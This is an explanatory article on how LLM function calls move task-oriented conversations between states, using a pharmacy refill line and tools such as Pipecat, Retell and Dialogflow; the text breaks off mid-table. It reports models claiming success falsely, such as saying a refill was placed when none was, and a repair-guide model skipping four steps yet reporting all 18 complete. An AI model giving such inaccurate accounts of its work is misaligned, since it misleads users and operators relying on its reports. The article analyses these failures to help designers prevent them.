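# Using LLM Function Calls to Control the Flow of a Conversation: How Reliable They Are Across Models and Over Long Conversations

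## How a function call can move a conversation forward

A task-oriented dialogue system is software that helps a person complete a specific task by talking or typing, such as booking a train or reordering a medicine. These conversations usually run in stages because some steps have to come before others. For example, a pharmacy must know who is calling before it reads out that person's list of medicines. For decades, programmers wrote the rules that moved a conversation from one stage to the next. In many newer systems, a large language model signals the move instead by writing a function call (also "tool call"), a structured request with a function name and arguments. The surrounding software, called the backend, receives the calls, checks them, runs them and holds the records.

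For example, a telephone line for refilling prescriptions might divide a conversation into five states. Each state is a stage with its own instructions and permitted functions.

| State | Purpose | Data functions | Transition functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| greet | Find out what the caller wants | none | `start_refill` (to verify identity) |
| verify identity | Match the caller to a patient record | `check_identity` | `identity_confirmed` (to choose prescription) |
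| choose prescription | Settle which medicine the caller needs | `list_prescriptions` | `select_prescription` (to confirm) |
| confirm | Read the order back and place it | `submit_refill` | `change_prescription` (back to choose prescription), `finish_call` (to end) |
| end | Say goodbye | none | none |

A data function reads or writes information and leaves the state as it was. A transition function moves the conversation to another state, and it may store something on the way, as `select_prescription` stores the caller's choice. In Pipecat, a toolkit for building conversational software, the same two kinds go by the names node functions and edge functions. The difference matters most when a call fails to come. Without `list_prescriptions` the caller doesn't hear her list and will probably ask for it again. Without `identity_confirmed`, every later turn runs under the wrong instructions.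 (A turn is one user message and the system's reply to it, including any calls.)

### What the model writes and what the backend runs

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes a context, which is the text so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the book's example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software generates all of the model's output by repeatedly picking a token from that distribution, adding it to the context and running the model again on the longer text.

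On the prescription line, the context has three parts: the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions for the current state; the schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of each permitted function's name, purpose and arguments; and the conversation history. OpenAI inserts the schemas into the system message in a syntax its models were trained on, so they take up room in the context and OpenAI charges for them as input.

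A model generates a function call token by token, just as it generates ordinary text. At the start of a reply, it can begin either a call or an ordinary sentence, and which one it begins depends on everything in the context, including the wording of the instructions, the function schemas, what the caller has just said and what earlier replies looked like. No separate component checks the conversation and decides when to move on. The reliability of these calls therefore has to be measured, and it can differ between models and between the third and thirtieth turns of a conversation.

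Writing a function call also does nothing by itself. The model creates a data structure that describes the call, and a separate program executes it. *Function calling using LLMs* (Prakash, 2025), a guide by an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, demonstrates this with a small shopping assistant. Anthropic's documentation, *How tool use works*, makes the same distinction. A model can describe sending an email or updating a record, but only a tool can do it.

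### One full cycle

Suppose the caller has reached the state choose prescription. A call to `list_prescriptions` has already returned two entries, `rx_1` for metformin and `rx_2` for lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine. The context includes this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "select_prescription",
  "description": "Record which prescription the caller wants refilled and move to confirmation. Use only after the caller has picked one.",
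  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "prescription_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "An id returned by list_prescriptions"
      }
    },
    "required": ["prescription_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The caller says, "The blood pressure one, please." She gives neither the name of the drug nor its id, so the model has to supply the id from the history. It writes:

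```json
{
  "call_id": "call_17",
  "name": "select_prescription",
  "arguments": { "prescription_id": "rx_2" }
}
```

The backend parses this and looks up `rx_2`. It checks that the prescription belongs to the verified caller and has refills left, stores the choice, and changes the state from choose prescription to confirm. Then it reports back:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_17",
  "output": {
    "status": "ok",
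    "state": "confirm",
    "medicine": "lisinopril 10 mg",
    "quantity": 30
  }
}
```

The shared id ties the result to the call, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies. LangChain, which makes a widely used framework for such systems, warns that a call with no matching result leaves the history malformed. The backend now sends the model a second request with the earlier messages, the call and the result. This request uses the confirm state's instructions and schemas, so `submit_refill` has replaced `select_prescription`. The model writes, "That's lisinopril, 10 milligrams, thirty tablets. Shall I order it?" This reply contains no function call, so the backend passes it to the caller and waits.

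One sentence from the caller thus took two requests to the model, and it could have taken more. In Anthropic's version the backend runs a loop that continues as long as the model's response stops on a request for a tool, and ends when it stops for any other reason. (Constrained decoding, which restricts the model's next-token choices so that a call must fit its schema, can guarantee the form of the call above. It has no bearing on whether `rx_2` was the right prescription.)

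A function call moves a conversation forward when the backend changes the model's instructions before the next request to the model. A LangChain tutorial builds a warranty desk this way. The backend keeps a variable, `current_step`, and reads it before each request to choose the prompt and the available functions. At first, the model has only `record_warranty_status`. When the model calls it with "in_warranty", the function stores the answer and advances the variable, and the next request offers only `record_issue_type`. Calling that function with "hardware" opens the last step, where the model can offer a solution or escalate to a human. The backend stores the variable outside the model so that it persists between user messages. Otherwise, the desk would lose its place after every message.

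### From hand-written routes to model-written calls

Staged conversation is much older than language models of this kind. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the dominant commercial design to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning system. The design centers on the frame, a form whose slots each take a certain type of value, such as a city, a date or an airline. The software works out the user's intent (what the person wants overall, such as finding a flight), extracts slot values from each sentence, and keeps a running record of what it has so far, which researchers call dialogue state tracking. Early commercial systems asked questions until every slot was full, then queried a database and reported back. On the prescription line, the intent would be "refill", and the slots would hold a name, a date of birth and a medicine.

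Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building such agents, combines slots with a finite state machine, which is a fixed set of states with explicit rules for moving between them. According to Google Cloud's *Flow-based agent basics*, the states are pages. Exactly one page is current at a time, and after each turn the conversation either stays there or moves to another. A page can have a form that lists the values to collect. Routes control the moves between pages. Each route requires the user's words to match an intent, a condition to hold, or both, and it may name a target page. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a user says "I would like to rent a car", which matches an intent for creating reservations. The route for that intent leads to a page named Pickup Location, and the page's form prompts the user for the location.

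On every turn, the software first checks routes that need an intent, then routes with only a condition, then handlers for special events, according to Google Cloud's *State handlers*. A designer can write a condition that becomes true when the last required value arrives, so the page changes even if nothing else in the system detects that the form is complete. If the user's words match no intent in scope, the platform raises a no-match event. Every flow has a handler for that event, and the designer cannot delete it.

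Language models already had a part in this design. They interpret what the user wants, and Google Cloud's *Generative versus deterministic* notes that this step can vary from run to run, but once the intent is settled, the designer fully controls what follows. In the newer design, the model reads the instructions and the whole conversation history, then interprets the caller, fills in the values and requests the move in a single output. The designer no longer has to supply sample phrases for each intent, and the system better handles a caller who says "the blood pressure one" or changes her mind mid-sentence. The drawback is that the step from interpreting the caller to moving the conversation is no longer code that someone can read and test line by line.

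Designers still use state machines. Google Cloud presents its newer product, CX Agent Studio, as the evolution of Dialogflow CX, but the migration advice in its *Flow-based agents* is to use language models for recognising intent and to keep the old flows for authentication and for collecting data in sequence. The prescription line's second state does those last two jobs. *Example dialog frameworks*, a set of lecture slides from a Stanford course on spoken language, notes a "resurgence in utility" of finite-state designs because components built on language models let a simple machine do a lot. A system whose model signals its own transitions falls between the two approaches, since the states and permitted moves are fixed in advance but the model's output triggers the moves.

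*Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made an early link between slot filling and function calls. Its method, FnCTOD, turned each topic of conversation into a function and the topic's slots into the function's arguments. When a user asked about museums in Cambridge, the model was meant to call `find_attraction` with the type "museum" before writing its reply. When the user narrowed the search to the centre of town, the next call repeated the type and added the area, so the latest call always held the full record of what the user wanted.

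Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 dialogues from MultiWOZ, a standard collection covering hotels, trains, restaurants, taxis and attractions. They measured joint goal accuracy, the share of turns on which every slot value is correct. GPT-4 averaged 62.6% across the five topics, against 57.0% for the best earlier prompting method, and scored 38.7% when all the topics in a conversation were counted together. These models are long out of date, so the percentages don't show how well current models would do, but two of the findings are still useful for designing a staged system. The first is that the models had less trouble choosing a function than filling in its arguments. GPT-3.5 chose the right function 95.5% of the time, and giving it the correct one did not improve its overall score. GPT-4 chose less accurately and gained almost six points when given the correct function. The second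 is that the models did better with less to read. When Li and colleagues showed short descriptions of all the functions, and then the full schema of only the one the model picked, GPT-3.5 scored 38.6%, up from 30.2% when it saw every schema at once. A small Llama 2 model that they had fine-tuned rose from 21.0% to 37.7%. Giving each state its own short list of functions narrows the choice in a similar way.

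However, FnCTOD's calls only kept a record. If the model omitted one, the record fell a turn behind, and the next call could correct it. On the prescription line, a transition call changes what the model can do next, so if the model omits one, the following turn may not undo the consequences.

### Why a missed transition is hard to notice

Suppose the caller gives her name and date of birth, and `check_identity` returns a match. A call to `identity_confirmed` is now due, but the model instead writes, "Thank you, you're verified. Which prescription do you need?" This is a missed call, a turn on which a call was due and none was made. The reply seems fine to the caller because it is correct and asks the right question, but the backend is still in verify identity. When she answers "lisinopril", the next request to the model still contains the instructions for checking identity and doesn't include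 the functions `list_prescriptions` or `select_prescription`. The model may ask for her date of birth again. It may also discuss the refill plausibly without a function to carry it out, then tell her that the order is in when the records show no order, which is a false success.

This is hard to spot in the transcript because the model can reply fluently whatever state the backend is in. The model generates its reply from the text in its context, and the state is a backend variable that affects the model only by determining which instructions and functions it receives. Once the sentence "you're verified, which prescription do you need?" is in the history, the model conditions on it too, so later replies will tend to fit a conversation that has moved on, even though the backend is still at the earlier step.

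The software does not raise an error either. By default, OpenAI's models may write no call, one call or several, and all of these are valid responses. In Anthropic's loop, a turn normally ends with a reply that contains no call. Whether a program catches a missing call therefore depends on the programmer, as OpenAI's sample programs for a toy horoscope service show. The Go version stops with an error if the model has not called the horoscope function. The Python version processes any calls it finds and sends its second request even if there are none.

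With a condition on the identity check, Dialogflow would have moved the conversation to the next page automatically here, and it would have flagged an answer that matched nothing. The older design can also fail silently, because a sentence that matches the wrong intent takes the caller to the wrong page without triggering a no-match event. But the software evaluates the rules every time.

The prescription line cannot simply copy the Go program's check, because on many turns there should be no transition. A caller who asks "is that the small white tablet?" should get an answer and stay in the same state. To distinguish her turn from one with a missed function call, the backend needs independent evidence that a transition was due. In the identity example, it has that evidence because `check_identity` returned a match, yet the turn ended with the state unchanged.

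## Laying out the states and the functions that connect them

A backend can tell that a transition was due only if someone has defined what finishes each state and which part of the system decides that it is finished. Current products give that decision to the model that talks to the caller, to a separate model step that judges the conversation after each turn, or to ordinary code that reads recorded data. PolyAI, which makes voice agents, offers versions of all three. Its advanced steps let the conversing model call transition functions, and its function steps run fixed Python code. Its default steps use language-model logic to apply conditions that the designer has configured, and the prompt in these steps cannot call a transition function.

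### Who decides that a state is finished

If the conversing model decides when to change state, it signals the move by calling a function such as `select_prescription`. This needs no extra component, because the model already has the conversation in its context. The call can also carry a value into the next state. faketut, a developer's blog, describes a voice receptionist built this way. Its greeting stage offers the function `move_to_main_convo`, and the code behind that function swaps in a new system prompt. Each request to move is a separate event that code can log, check or refuse. The weakness is that the model may not make the call when it should.

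A separate judge suits states whose end is a matter of interpretation, such as whether someone has described a feeling fully enough, which no database field could settle. Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues built a chatbot for a self-administered form of psychotherapy, described in *Structure Matters* (2026). It has 12 states, running from a greeting through emotions and their triggers to an exercise and a goodbye. In several of them, a dedicated prompt asks a model whether the user's messages so far meet the emotional and informational criteria for moving on. A rule in code also requires at least two user messages in the state about the user's emotion and four in the state for open-ended talk, which keeps the judge from approving a move after a single "I feel sad."

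The software gets an answer from a judge on every turn, so the check does not depend on the conversing model making a call. This usually requires another model request, which a telephone caller hears as a pause. The judge can also be wrong, and Elahimanesh and colleagues do not report how often theirs was right. A judge can also use function calls. *Managing Transitions*, the documentation for Bolna, another voice platform, describes a routing model that receives each possible transition as a function. The function's description is the condition the designer wrote, such as "Customer provides a valid order number".

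Code gives the same answer every time for the same input, and a programmer can test it without running a model. Bolna checks its rules, which need no model call, before it runs the routing model. One built-in variable counts the user's messages in the current state, so a designer can send a caller to a human after two failed attempts. *Beyond IVR*, a 2026 benchmark of customer-support agents, includes an agent that uses similar rules for every move between states. After each tool runs, a control component reads the result, evaluates the conditions in the company's procedure and picks the next state.

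Rules only work if they have the data they need. If a caller says her age, an earlier step has to extract the number before a rule can compare it with 18. If that step gets the age wrong, the rule will move the conversation based on the wrong value.

Many systems mix these methods. In Salesforce's *Agent Script Example*, the model evaluates the customer's answer and sets a step variable, which a router uses to pick the next stage. *SHERPA* (2025), a framework for running models inside state machines, lets either rules or a model choose among the transitions the current state permits. Mixed designs need a clear order of evaluation. In Bolna's product, an unconditional transition fires before the routing model runs, so any model-judged transitions on the same state are never evaluated unless the designer changes the priorities.

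### Nodes and branch tables in Pipecat Flows

Pipecat Flows, the part of Pipecat that handles staged conversations, represents a conversation as a graph of nodes, which correspond to the prescription line's states. Pipecat's stated reason for this design is that one long prompt with many tools leads to more errors than a series of focused steps. Each node needs task messages, which are the instructions for that step, and usually lists some functions. According to Pipecat's *Nodes & Messages*, a node can also set a role message, which describes the system's personality and applies until another node replaces it.

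A designer can write the graph as a configuration file. The first two states of the prescription line might look like this:

```yaml
nodes:
  greet:
    task_messages:
      - role: developer
        content: Greet the caller and find out what she needs.
    functions:
      - name: start_refill
        transition_only: true
        description: The caller wants to refill a prescription.
        transition_to: verify_identity
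  verify_identity:
    task_messages:
      - role: developer
        content: Get the caller's name and date of birth, then check them.
    functions:
      - name: check_identity
        transition_to:
          field: matched
          cases:
            true: choose_prescription
```

The conversation starts in `greet`, where the model can call only `start_refill`, a transition-only function. The function takes no arguments and runs no code, so the file has to supply the description that the model reads. When the caller says she is out of tablets, the model calls `start_refill`, and the software loads the instructions and functions of `verify_identity`. By default, the software then runs the model immediately, so the model asks about her name without waiting for her to speak again.

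`check_identity` has to look up the patient, so a programmer writes a Python function for it. Pipecat builds the schema from that function's parameters and docstring. The function returns a result with a field called `matched`. The `transition_to` entry here is a branch table, which uses the value of that field to pick the next node. If the value is true, the conversation moves to `choose_prescription`. If it is false, the conversation stays where it is, because the table has no matching case and no default, and the model can ask for the details again. Pipecat's *Functions* has a very similar example, in which a function named `verify_birthday` leads to a node named `get_prescriptions`.

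With separate functions, the model has to call `check_identity`, read the result and then call `identity_confirmed`. The branch table makes the second call unnecessary, so the model can't miss it. The model could still fail to call `check_identity`. Pipecat's sample role message tells the model that it must always use a function to progress.

A function is an edge function if its entry in the configuration file includes `transition_to`, and a node function if it doesn't. The Python code returns its result with a marker indicating that the file sets the destination, and Pipecat raises an error if the code specifies a node. Because the destination is in the file, someone who isn't an engineer can change where a step leads. In a flow written entirely in code, the function returns the next node. Pipecat recommends this all-code approach when the available functions depend on what has already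 happened in the conversation, or when an argument needs a strict list of allowed values.

A flow can reuse its steps. In one of Pipecat's examples, a clinic line uses the same steps to verify callers before booking or cancelling an appointment. Flows works only with text models because it changes the instructions and functions in the middle of a session, which the interfaces of the speech-to-speech models that Pipecat lists don't allow.

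### Retell's states and edges

In the multi-prompt agent, an older product from the telephone-agent platform Retell AI, the model that talks to the caller also signals every move between states. It receives a general prompt followed by the current state's prompt, and it can call general functions, such as `end_call`, as well as the current state's functions. Each edge from one state to another is given to the model as a function too. The designer explains in the state prompt when to take the edge, for instance once the caller has answered all the questions. An edge can have parameters, which carry details such as the caller's name into later prompts. Because each edge is its own function, looking something up and changing state based on the result are separate calls, with no branch table to combine the two steps.

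Retell AI's *What's LLM States* warns designers not to create too many edges, because they can confuse the model and cause a wrong transition. Retell publishes no measurements with this advice, but it fits Li and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 did worse when given every schema. Retell also recommends putting closely related steps in one state, since fewer states mean fewer transitions that can go wrong. A designer can merge too many steps, though, because each merged state has a longer prompt and more functions.

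Retell is now retiring this type of agent. According to Retell AI's *Upcoming deprecations*, customers can create new ones until December 15, 2026 and edit existing ones until February 1, 2027, after which Retell will convert them to its newer "conversation flow" agents. The retirement is little evidence about whether model-called transitions work. When a customer asked earlier, in *Clarification on Multi-Prompt Agent Legacy Status*, why the product was labeled "legacy", Retell's support staff answered that the label did not reflect problems with reliability or tool calls. That answer is weak evidence, because it also said the product would not go away in the foreseeable future, and Retell is now retiring it.

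The newer agents replace edge functions with conditions. Retell AI's *Transition conditions* sets out the order in which the software checks them:

1. If the state has an unconditional edge, the conversation takes it as soon as the user responds.
2. Code evaluates comparisons over stored variables from top to bottom, and the first true one wins.
3. A model reads all the conditions written in ordinary language and picks the best match, or none.
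4. If nothing has matched, the conversation takes the fallback edge if there is one, and otherwise stays in the same state.

Retell warns again that the more conditions the model has to compare, the harder it is to pick the right one. It also reports that if the instructions contain numbered labels such as "Step 2", the model can confuse those numbers with the numbers of its transition options and move the conversation when no condition has been met. Retell recommends using letters or descriptive names instead.

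### One prompt for the whole flow

A designer can also do without states. Robino (2025), in *Conversation Routines*, put entire procedures into single system prompts. The prompt for a train-ticket desk names the available functions and the details to collect, then lays out three phases for searching, validating and booking. It uses indented lists, IF and ELSE branches and loops instead of program code, and sets a limit of three attempts to validate a detail. The model has to infer the current step from the conversation each time it replies, because no backend variable holds it.

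People who know the business but don't write software can maintain such a prompt, and the conversation can be more flexible than a rigid program would allow. In Robino's ticket session, the agent asks for a clear "yes" or "no" before booking. The customer answers "tutto corretto" ("all correct"), and the model sensibly books the ticket, whereas a program that accepted only "yes" would have asked again.

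Robino tested the desk himself on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and reports success in almost all cases but gives no count. A second prototype guides a technician through an 18-step repair of a conveyor belt, and its printed session shows the risk of letting the model keep track of progress. After step 13, which restarts the belt in manual mode, the model goes straight to step 18, the last step, and reports that all steps are complete. It skips the sensor inspection, the test in automatic mode and the five minutes of observation that the manual requires in between. Its closing report lists only steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 13. Robino presents the session as an example of the model following its instructions. Nothing in the design could have flagged the jump, but if each step had been a state, there would have been no transition from step 13 to step 18.

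A current model would probably make that error less often, and a single prompt is a reasonable start for many tasks. Retell AI now recommends one for a first version and says that dividing a conversation into nodes is "not automatically more reliable". Sarvam AI's *Multi-state agents* also advises starting with one state, and suggests adding more when a single prompt can't express the flow cleanly or when some functions must be available only in certain phases. The prescription line meets the second condition because `list_prescriptions` must be unavailable until the pharmacy knows who is calling.

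### Should the model own the control flow?

Rasa, a company that sells software for building conversational assistants, argues that business procedures should never depend on a model choosing the next step. In *Process Calling*, Nichol (2025) objects to designs that give a model a set of small functions and either let it guess the order or describe the order in a long prompt. He compares them to programs full of GOTO statements, which could jump anywhere and were hard to debug. Nobody can say for certain why the model called one function and not another, and programmers can't rely on a condition being true before or after a given step. The order of the steps comes from sampling instead of from rules that someone can inspect.

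In Nichol's alternative, the model starts a long-running process that stores the state, runs the business logic and uses the model to ask the user for whatever it needs. On the prescription line, the model would start a refill process once. The process would request a name and date of birth, check them and continue by itself, so it would not depend on the model to call `identity_confirmed`.

Robino objects that Rasa's hard-coded rules may require coding skills and tend to reproduce the mechanical feel of older systems. Rasa replies that its flows describe only the information and branching that a task needs, and leave open the paths a conversation can take. Nichol adds that code generation makes the rules quick to write. He also claims up to 80% lower token use and up to eight times lower latency, but describes no test to support either number.

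Daily, the company that develops Pipecat, sees structure mostly as a way to make up for what models can't yet do. Daily's *Benchmarking LLMs for Voice Agent Use Cases* says that its engineers use Pipecat Flows to model workflows as state transitions and try to keep functions few and simple. They expect to need less of this structure for the same tasks as models improve, but they expect to keep using it because customers keep asking for longer and more complicated conversations. The post's rule of thumb is that builders will always want 20% more than the best models can easily do.

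Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Nichol's article ends by inviting readers to build with Rasa's product, and Daily sells services for the kind of voice agents that Pipecat is used to build. They agree on using explicit states today but differ on whether the need for them will shrink, which depends on what the states are for. A better model weakens the case for states meant to raise accuracy. But a pharmacy that needs to show that an unverified caller can never hear a patient's list of medicines still needs a rule in code, even if the model's error rate is low.

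Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested the accuracy part of the dispute. They gave a model projects of 15 steps with prerequisites. A simulated user then asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again. The model had to carry out each permitted step exactly once, and the experiment varied only how the state of the project reached it. These are the results for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, when it did not reason before each turn:

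| How the state reached the model | Share of projects handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Conversation history only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist on every turn | 55% |
| A direct instruction on every turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, plus code that refused forbidden steps | 98% |

Showing the model an accurate record was not enough. In one session with the checklist, the model noted that a step was marked as done and then carried it out again. Reliability rose as code took over more of the control, which supports Nichol. But the results also support Daily's expectation. When the model reasoned before each turn, the gaps narrowed, and refusing forbidden steps no longer gave a significant advantage over instructions alone. Reasoning takes time, however, and Daily says a natural telephone conversation needs a reply within 1.5 seconds.

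Enforcement helped only in some cases. On a set of airline tasks, it raised the large model's success rate from 39% to 54% but made no difference for a smaller model that rarely broke the rules. On another benchmark, the model had to recognise from free text when to act. Showing it the record worked at least as well there as any stricter method, and when a mistaken judgement was enforced, the smaller model scored lower than it did with the history alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement helps when violations are common and the decision can be made from the recorded state.

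The evidence from human users about structure is less decisive. Elahimanesh and colleagues randomly assigned 66 people to their 12-state chatbot, to the same prompts merged into one, or to a plain chatbot. After eight days, users rated the 12-state version 3.96 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.04 for the merged prompt. Ratings for trust, empathy and satisfaction did not differ reliably. The 12-state version also had a long-term memory that the others lacked, which may explain its higher naturalness rating, and the trial did not measure whether the conversations followed the right order. Still, the naturalness ratings suggest that explicit states need not make a conversation feel mechanical.

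### The prescription line's state table

For each state, faketut recommends writing down what must be true on entry, what must be true before leaving and which functions the model may call. Done for the prescription line, with the next states added, this gives the following table:

| State | Entry condition | Exit condition | Permitted functions | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| greet | The call has connected | The caller has asked for a refill | `start_refill` | verify identity |
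| verify identity | The caller has asked for a refill | `check_identity` has returned a match | `check_identity`, `identity_confirmed` | choose prescription; end after three failed checks |
| choose prescription | A verified patient is on record | The caller has picked one of her prescriptions, and it has refills left | `list_prescriptions`, `select_prescription` | confirm; end if nothing on her list has refills left |
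| confirm | A chosen prescription is on record | The order is on record, the caller has declined it, or she wants a different medicine | `submit_refill`, `change_prescription`, `finish_call` | end; choose prescription if she wants a different medicine |
| end | The order is on record, the caller has declined it, or the line cannot help her | The goodbye is over | none | none |

The two early exits to the end state have no function for the model to call, because the backend handles them itself. Without these exits, a caller whose details never match would stay in the verify identity state until she hung up. Counting failed checks is fairer here than counting turns, since a caller can easily spend two turns spelling her surname.

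The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests how to divide the other moves. The model should signal the moves that depend on interpreting language, such as whether the caller wants a refill, which medicine she means and whether she has changed her mind. Other moves depend on records, such as whether her identity matches, whether a prescription has refills left and whether the order exists. The model may still make the function call for these, but the backend should check it against the exit condition before changing the state. The pharmacy could also drop `identity_confirmed` and use the result of `check_identity` to pick the next state, as in the Pipecat version above.

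An entry condition has to hold on every route into a state, including a return from a later state. When the caller goes back from confirm to choose a different medicine, her verified identity is still on record, so she doesn't have to prove it again. But unless `change_prescription` erases her earlier choice, the entry condition for confirm is already true before she picks a new medicine. If the conversation then moves to confirm too early, she will hear the old medicine read back.

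## Getting the model to make the call

A state table determines which functions the model may call, but the model still has to write the call, and the backend has to recognise it. Serving software runs the model and answers the backend's requests. It formats the instructions, schemas and history as one long text, lets the model continue that text, and searches the continuation for calls.

### From schema to structured call

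A component called the chat template builds the text. It puts the instructions, schemas and messages in a fixed order and separates them with special markers, such as one that opens the user's turn. For Claude, Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the order as a line announcing the tools, formatting instructions, the schemas, and then the operator's system prompt. The text normally ends with a marker that opens the model's turn.

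A faulty template can make a good model look unreliable. *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, silently dropped one argument to the template of Kimi K2, an open-weight model. The resulting text lacked the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model had no cue to begin a call or a reply. Kimi's developers fixed the template by declaring the argument explicitly.

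The model learns the format of a call in training. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, fine-tuned small models on examples that write every call in the same JSON format, then scored them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which compares a model's calls with reference calls. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B got 0.6% right, the fine-tuned version got 40.7%, and the version that Qwen's developers trained to follow instructions got 87.9%. Instruction training alone doesn't guarantee a high score. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 20.9%, while a copy that Popescu and colleagues fine-tuned from the base model scored 78.4%. vLLM's *Tool Calling* also warns that the smaller Llama models often fail to write calls in the correct format.

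MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), a post by the developers of a program for constrained decoding, prints the raw output of DeepSeek V4 when it calls a weather function. In the same layout, the call from the prescription line would look like this, with each special marker described in words:

```text
The blood pressure medicine on the list is lisinopril, rx_2.
(marker: reasoning ends)
Okay, the lisinopril.
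(marker: calls begin)
(marker: call to select_prescription begins)
(marker: string argument prescription_id begins) rx_2 (marker: argument ends)
(marker: call ends)
(marker: calls end)
```

A parser finds the markers and converts this text into a structure that the backend can read. In OpenAI's older message format, which many serving programs copy, the result is:

```json
{
  "content": "Okay, the lisinopril.",
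  "tool_calls": [{
    "type": "function",
    "function": {
      "name": "select_prescription",
      "arguments": "{\"prescription_id\": \"rx_2\"}"
    }
  }]
}
```

Other models write the same call differently. Some Llama models produce a Python list, `[select_prescription(prescription_id='rx_2')]`, with no markers. Anyone running an open-weight model on vLLM therefore has to start the server with the parser that matches the model, and sometimes with a particular template.

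If no parser runs, the function call stays in the message text. LiveKit's *Your model isn't bad at tool calling* shows such a message, with the call in `content`, written in the model's native syntax, and an empty `tool_calls` field. On the prescription line, the caller would hear the function call read aloud, and the state would not change. LiveKit advises developers who see this to stop adjusting prompts and schemas, because only changing the serving software will help.

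NVIDIA's *Tool calling probe snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* gives an idea of how much a parser can matter. Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 checks on version 1.2 of Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving software, and NVIDIA traced 18 of those failures to the parser or to the way Dynamo passed results on. After repairs, the same model failed two. A designer who sees missing calls should therefore look at the raw output before rewriting any instructions. (Faults like these are one reason that two hosts of the same open-weight model can give different results.)

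### What constrained decoding changes

Constrained decoding works on the model's probabilities before the software picks a token. At each step, a program uses the schema to work out which tokens could still lead to a valid call. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

```text
p'(t) = p(t) / Z    if token t is allowed
p'(t) = 0           if it is not

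Z = the sum of p over all allowed tokens
```

Suppose the backend has rewritten the schema of `select_prescription` for this caller, so that `prescription_id` has an enum, a closed list of permitted values, containing `rx_1` and `rx_2`. She has said "the blood pressure one", and the model is about to write the value. With invented probabilities, and counting each id as one token, the calculation is:

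| Next token | Model's probability | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| `rx_2` | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| `rx_1` | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| `lisinopril` | 0.35 | 0 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0 |

Here Z is 0.60, so the probability of `rx_2` rises to 0.50 / 0.60, or about 0.83. The constraint has removed a likely error, since the backend could not have looked up a prescription with the id "lisinopril".

Now suppose she asks for an inhaler that isn't on her list. The model might give `rx_2` a probability of 0.06 and `rx_1` 0.04, with the other 0.90 on tokens outside the enum. The constraint excludes those tokens and rescales the rest, so `rx_2` gets 0.60 and `rx_1` gets 0.40. The model will then write a valid request for a medicine she didn't ask for. With a third value such as `not_on_list`, some of the probability would go to a correct answer instead.

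*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested small models choosing among tool names. The share of probability that the constraint removed strongly predicted whether it would spoil a correct answer when that share was above about 0.48, but not when it was lower. The share is 0.40 in the lisinopril example and 0.90 in the inhaler example. The threshold is a rough guide because it comes from an exploratory analysis, with an interval of 0.32 to 0.52.

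The method guarantees only that the function's name will be on the list, the required arguments will be present with the right types, and an enum argument will hold one of its listed values. This does not ensure that a call was needed at that point, that the model chose the right function, or that the values are correct. For example, a schema can force `date_of_birth` to be a string, but the model may still fill in the wrong date.

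*XGrammar-2* (2026), the research paper on MLC's program, measured both form and correctness on BFCL. These are the results for four older Llama models:

| Model | Calls that fit the schema, without and with the constraint | Correct calls, without and with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% → 100% | 6% → 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% → 100% | 33% → 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% → 100% | 59% → 81% |
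| Llama-3.1-70B | 52% → 100% | 46% → 86% |

The gains are large because these models wrote so many malformed calls to begin with. About 14% of the largest model's calls were still wrong once their form was perfect. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores correctness separately from form, but its function-call score gives half the marks for choosing the right function and half for including the required parameters, so a call with the wrong date of birth could get full marks.

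OpenAI offers constrained function calls through strict mode, which it recommends always turning on. The schema must forbid extra properties and mark every field as required. The model then has to fill in every field, so a designer should let optional fields be null. Otherwise, the model may invent a value. OpenAI's newer Responses interface converts ordinary schemas to strict form when it can and falls back to unconstrained calls when it can't. In the older Chat Completions interface, strict mode is off unless the developer turns it on.

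Frameworks can lose part of the constraint when they generate a schema. For example, when Pipecat builds a schema from a Python function, it does not yet turn a fixed list of options into an enum. The list can only go in the function's description, which the model may ignore, so a designer who needs a strict enum has to write the schema by hand.

A token limit can also cut off a call, whatever the schema requires. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens per maths problem with reasoning turned on, and the reasoning used all of them, leaving none for an answer. The same limit on the prescription line could produce what looks like a missed call.

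Most importantly for a staged conversation, strict mode often prevents malformed calls without affecting whether the model makes a call at all. In the design that MLC describes, the model writes free text by default, and the schema takes effect only after the model has produced the marker that opens a call.

Constraining the format of the whole reply can cause missed calls. Some designers require every reply to be JSON, for example to attach a mood label for the voice. According to *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the grammar that enforces this format can prevent the model from generating the tokens that open a tool call. Lee summarises the paper's result as tool use falling from 100% to zero in every open-weight model tested.

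### Automatic, required and named calls

Developers can also control whether the model makes a call at all. OpenAI, Anthropic, vLLM and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* offer nearly the same choices under different names:

| What the model may write | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
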